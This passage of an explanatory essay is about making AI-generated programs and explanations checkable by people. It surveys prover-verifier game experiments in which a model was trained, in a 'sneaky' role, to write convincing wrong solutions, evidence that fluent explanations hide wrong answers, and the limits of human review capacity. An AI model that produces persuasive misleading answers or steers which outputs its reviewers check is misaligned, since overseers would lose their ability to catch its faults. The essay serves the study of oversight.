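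A researcher in probabilistic programming, which expresses statistical models as programs, replied that people choose the building blocks as well as supplying the names. A program that draws handwritten characters can be made of pen strokes, and a program that models sales over time can combine a trend, a yearly cycle and a sudden change. A reader who knew the language could recognise a cycle added to a trend even if the names were scrambled. Language models can also supply missing names, as they did for LILO's learned functions.

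Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with part of this but thinks Wentworth's title is too strong. A model that solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to interpret than one that needs 5,000, but people can't interpret a model with a trillion parameters or one with a quadrillion. Byrnes doubts that a model of the whole world would still be meaningful to people, since it would have to cover everything from the usual colour of tyres to which inequality to try in a proof. Such a model might be a billion times more complicated than one for handwriting. Nobody knows how to put English labels on a great physicist's hunches.

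The probabilistic programmer pointed to game engines and epidemic simulators, which are too complex for any one person to understand fully but can still be inspected and improved. These systems are large and legible, but people wrote them piece by piece for others to read, whereas Byrnes's doubt is about models that a machine learns. PoE-World's learned model of a single Atari game already ran to thousands of lines, which supports his doubt as far as length is concerned. Library learning shows that machines can build reusable parts, though so far only in narrow fields.

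An experiment could separate the contributions of names and structure. Researchers would give people a machine-written program, either with its names intact or with random strings in their place, and ask them to predict what it does on new inputs. The difference in accuracy would measure how much the names help. Researchers could then repeat the test with longer programs to see whether structure keeps helping.

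### What clearer answers cost

Researchers have measured more directly how much capability language models lose when their written answers must be readable, because they can train the same model with and without pressure to be clear. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes an experiment in which OpenAI researchers trained a large model to solve grade-school math problems. A small model, with about a thousandth of the large one's pretraining compute, learned to judge whether solutions were correct. The large model earned rewards for convincing this judge, with correct solutions in a "helpful" role and wrong ones in a "sneaky" role. The judge then trained on the new solutions, including the misleading ones, and the process repeated.

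OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes an experiment in which people had 45 seconds to check each solution. They made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a model trained only to be correct as on less optimised ones. Training against a small judge model kept the solutions easy to check but produced only half the gain in accuracy. Final accuracy was about 60% with the judge and 80% without.

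The researchers warned that this 20-point gap might overstate the loss, because the model had to work out the answer and justify it in the same text. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* tests this by having one model, the solver, work out the answer and another, the translator, rewrite the solution. On similar problems, the solver alone was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 56.9% after translation. A version of the 2024 method reached 22.3%. In training, the translator was rewarded for being convincing when the solver was right and penalized for it when the solver was wrong.

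Most of the 2024 loss may therefore have come from using one text for two purposes. However, the newer experiment used small models and easy problems, and nobody tested whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how useful a model's written reasoning is to a weaker reader. They cut off the reasoning of 12 open models at various points, gave the first part to a much smaller model and recorded how often it could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to produce less helpful reasoning (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate at 81%, ranked second to last for helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was third in accuracy at 70%, ranked first, so a model can be both accurate and helpful, at least when the reader is another language model.

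### Reading the explanation instead

If a model can explain any program in plain English, a designer might let it write whatever code works best and have people read the explanation. The amount of code people can read would then no longer limit the system, but they would have to trust the model's explanations, which can be just as fluent when they are wrong.

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help people judge answers. They showed 19 undergraduates a model's answers to competition mathematics problems, half of them wrong. The students judged 83.6% correctly when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's explanation. With about 150 judgments in each condition, the drop could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that explanations helped. The students could check most answers themselves.

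Explanations did help weaker judges. Language models that had to answer without first reasoning were correct 55% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it. People who oversee very capable systems may be more like these models than like the students. If so, they would depend on the explanation, and a misleading one could do the most harm.

Better models don't always give better explanations. Zhu and colleagues compared seven models and found that the most accurate ones tended to do worst at helping judges tell right answers from wrong ones, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to spot. Preference training, which teaches a model to write answers that people like, had a similar effect on one small model. After the training, judges who read an explanation rejected 60% of the wrong answers they had accepted without one, down from 72%. New information helped, such as a comparison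 with the model's other attempts or the result of an outside fact check, but rewording the explanations or stating the model's confidence didn't fix the problem.

This favours readable code over explanations, because a reader can run code on a case they choose and check the result. A designer could make explanations testable too, by having a separate model rebuild the program from the explanation, as LINT does, and comparing the two programs. The comparison would catch an explanation that is wrong about ordinary behaviour but would probably miss a rare exception. If a program misbehaves on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have only a 1% chance of revealing it. A machine-checked proof that the two programs always agree would rule out even rare differences, and people would then need to read only the simpler program.

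Without such a proof, the number of reviewers limits how much code a designer can use safely. Suppose a system writes 1,000 programs a day, each 100 lines long, and ten reviewers can each check six a day. They read 6% of the programs, so if they notice 80% of the faults in those, they catch fewer than 5% of all the faults. Checking all 1,000 would take 167 reviewers, and doubling the system's output would halve the share of faults that ten reviewers catch. The team can do better by reading the most dangerous programs first. If only 50 control anything dangerous, ten reviewers can check all of those every day, provided the model that wrote the programs doesn't also select the 50.
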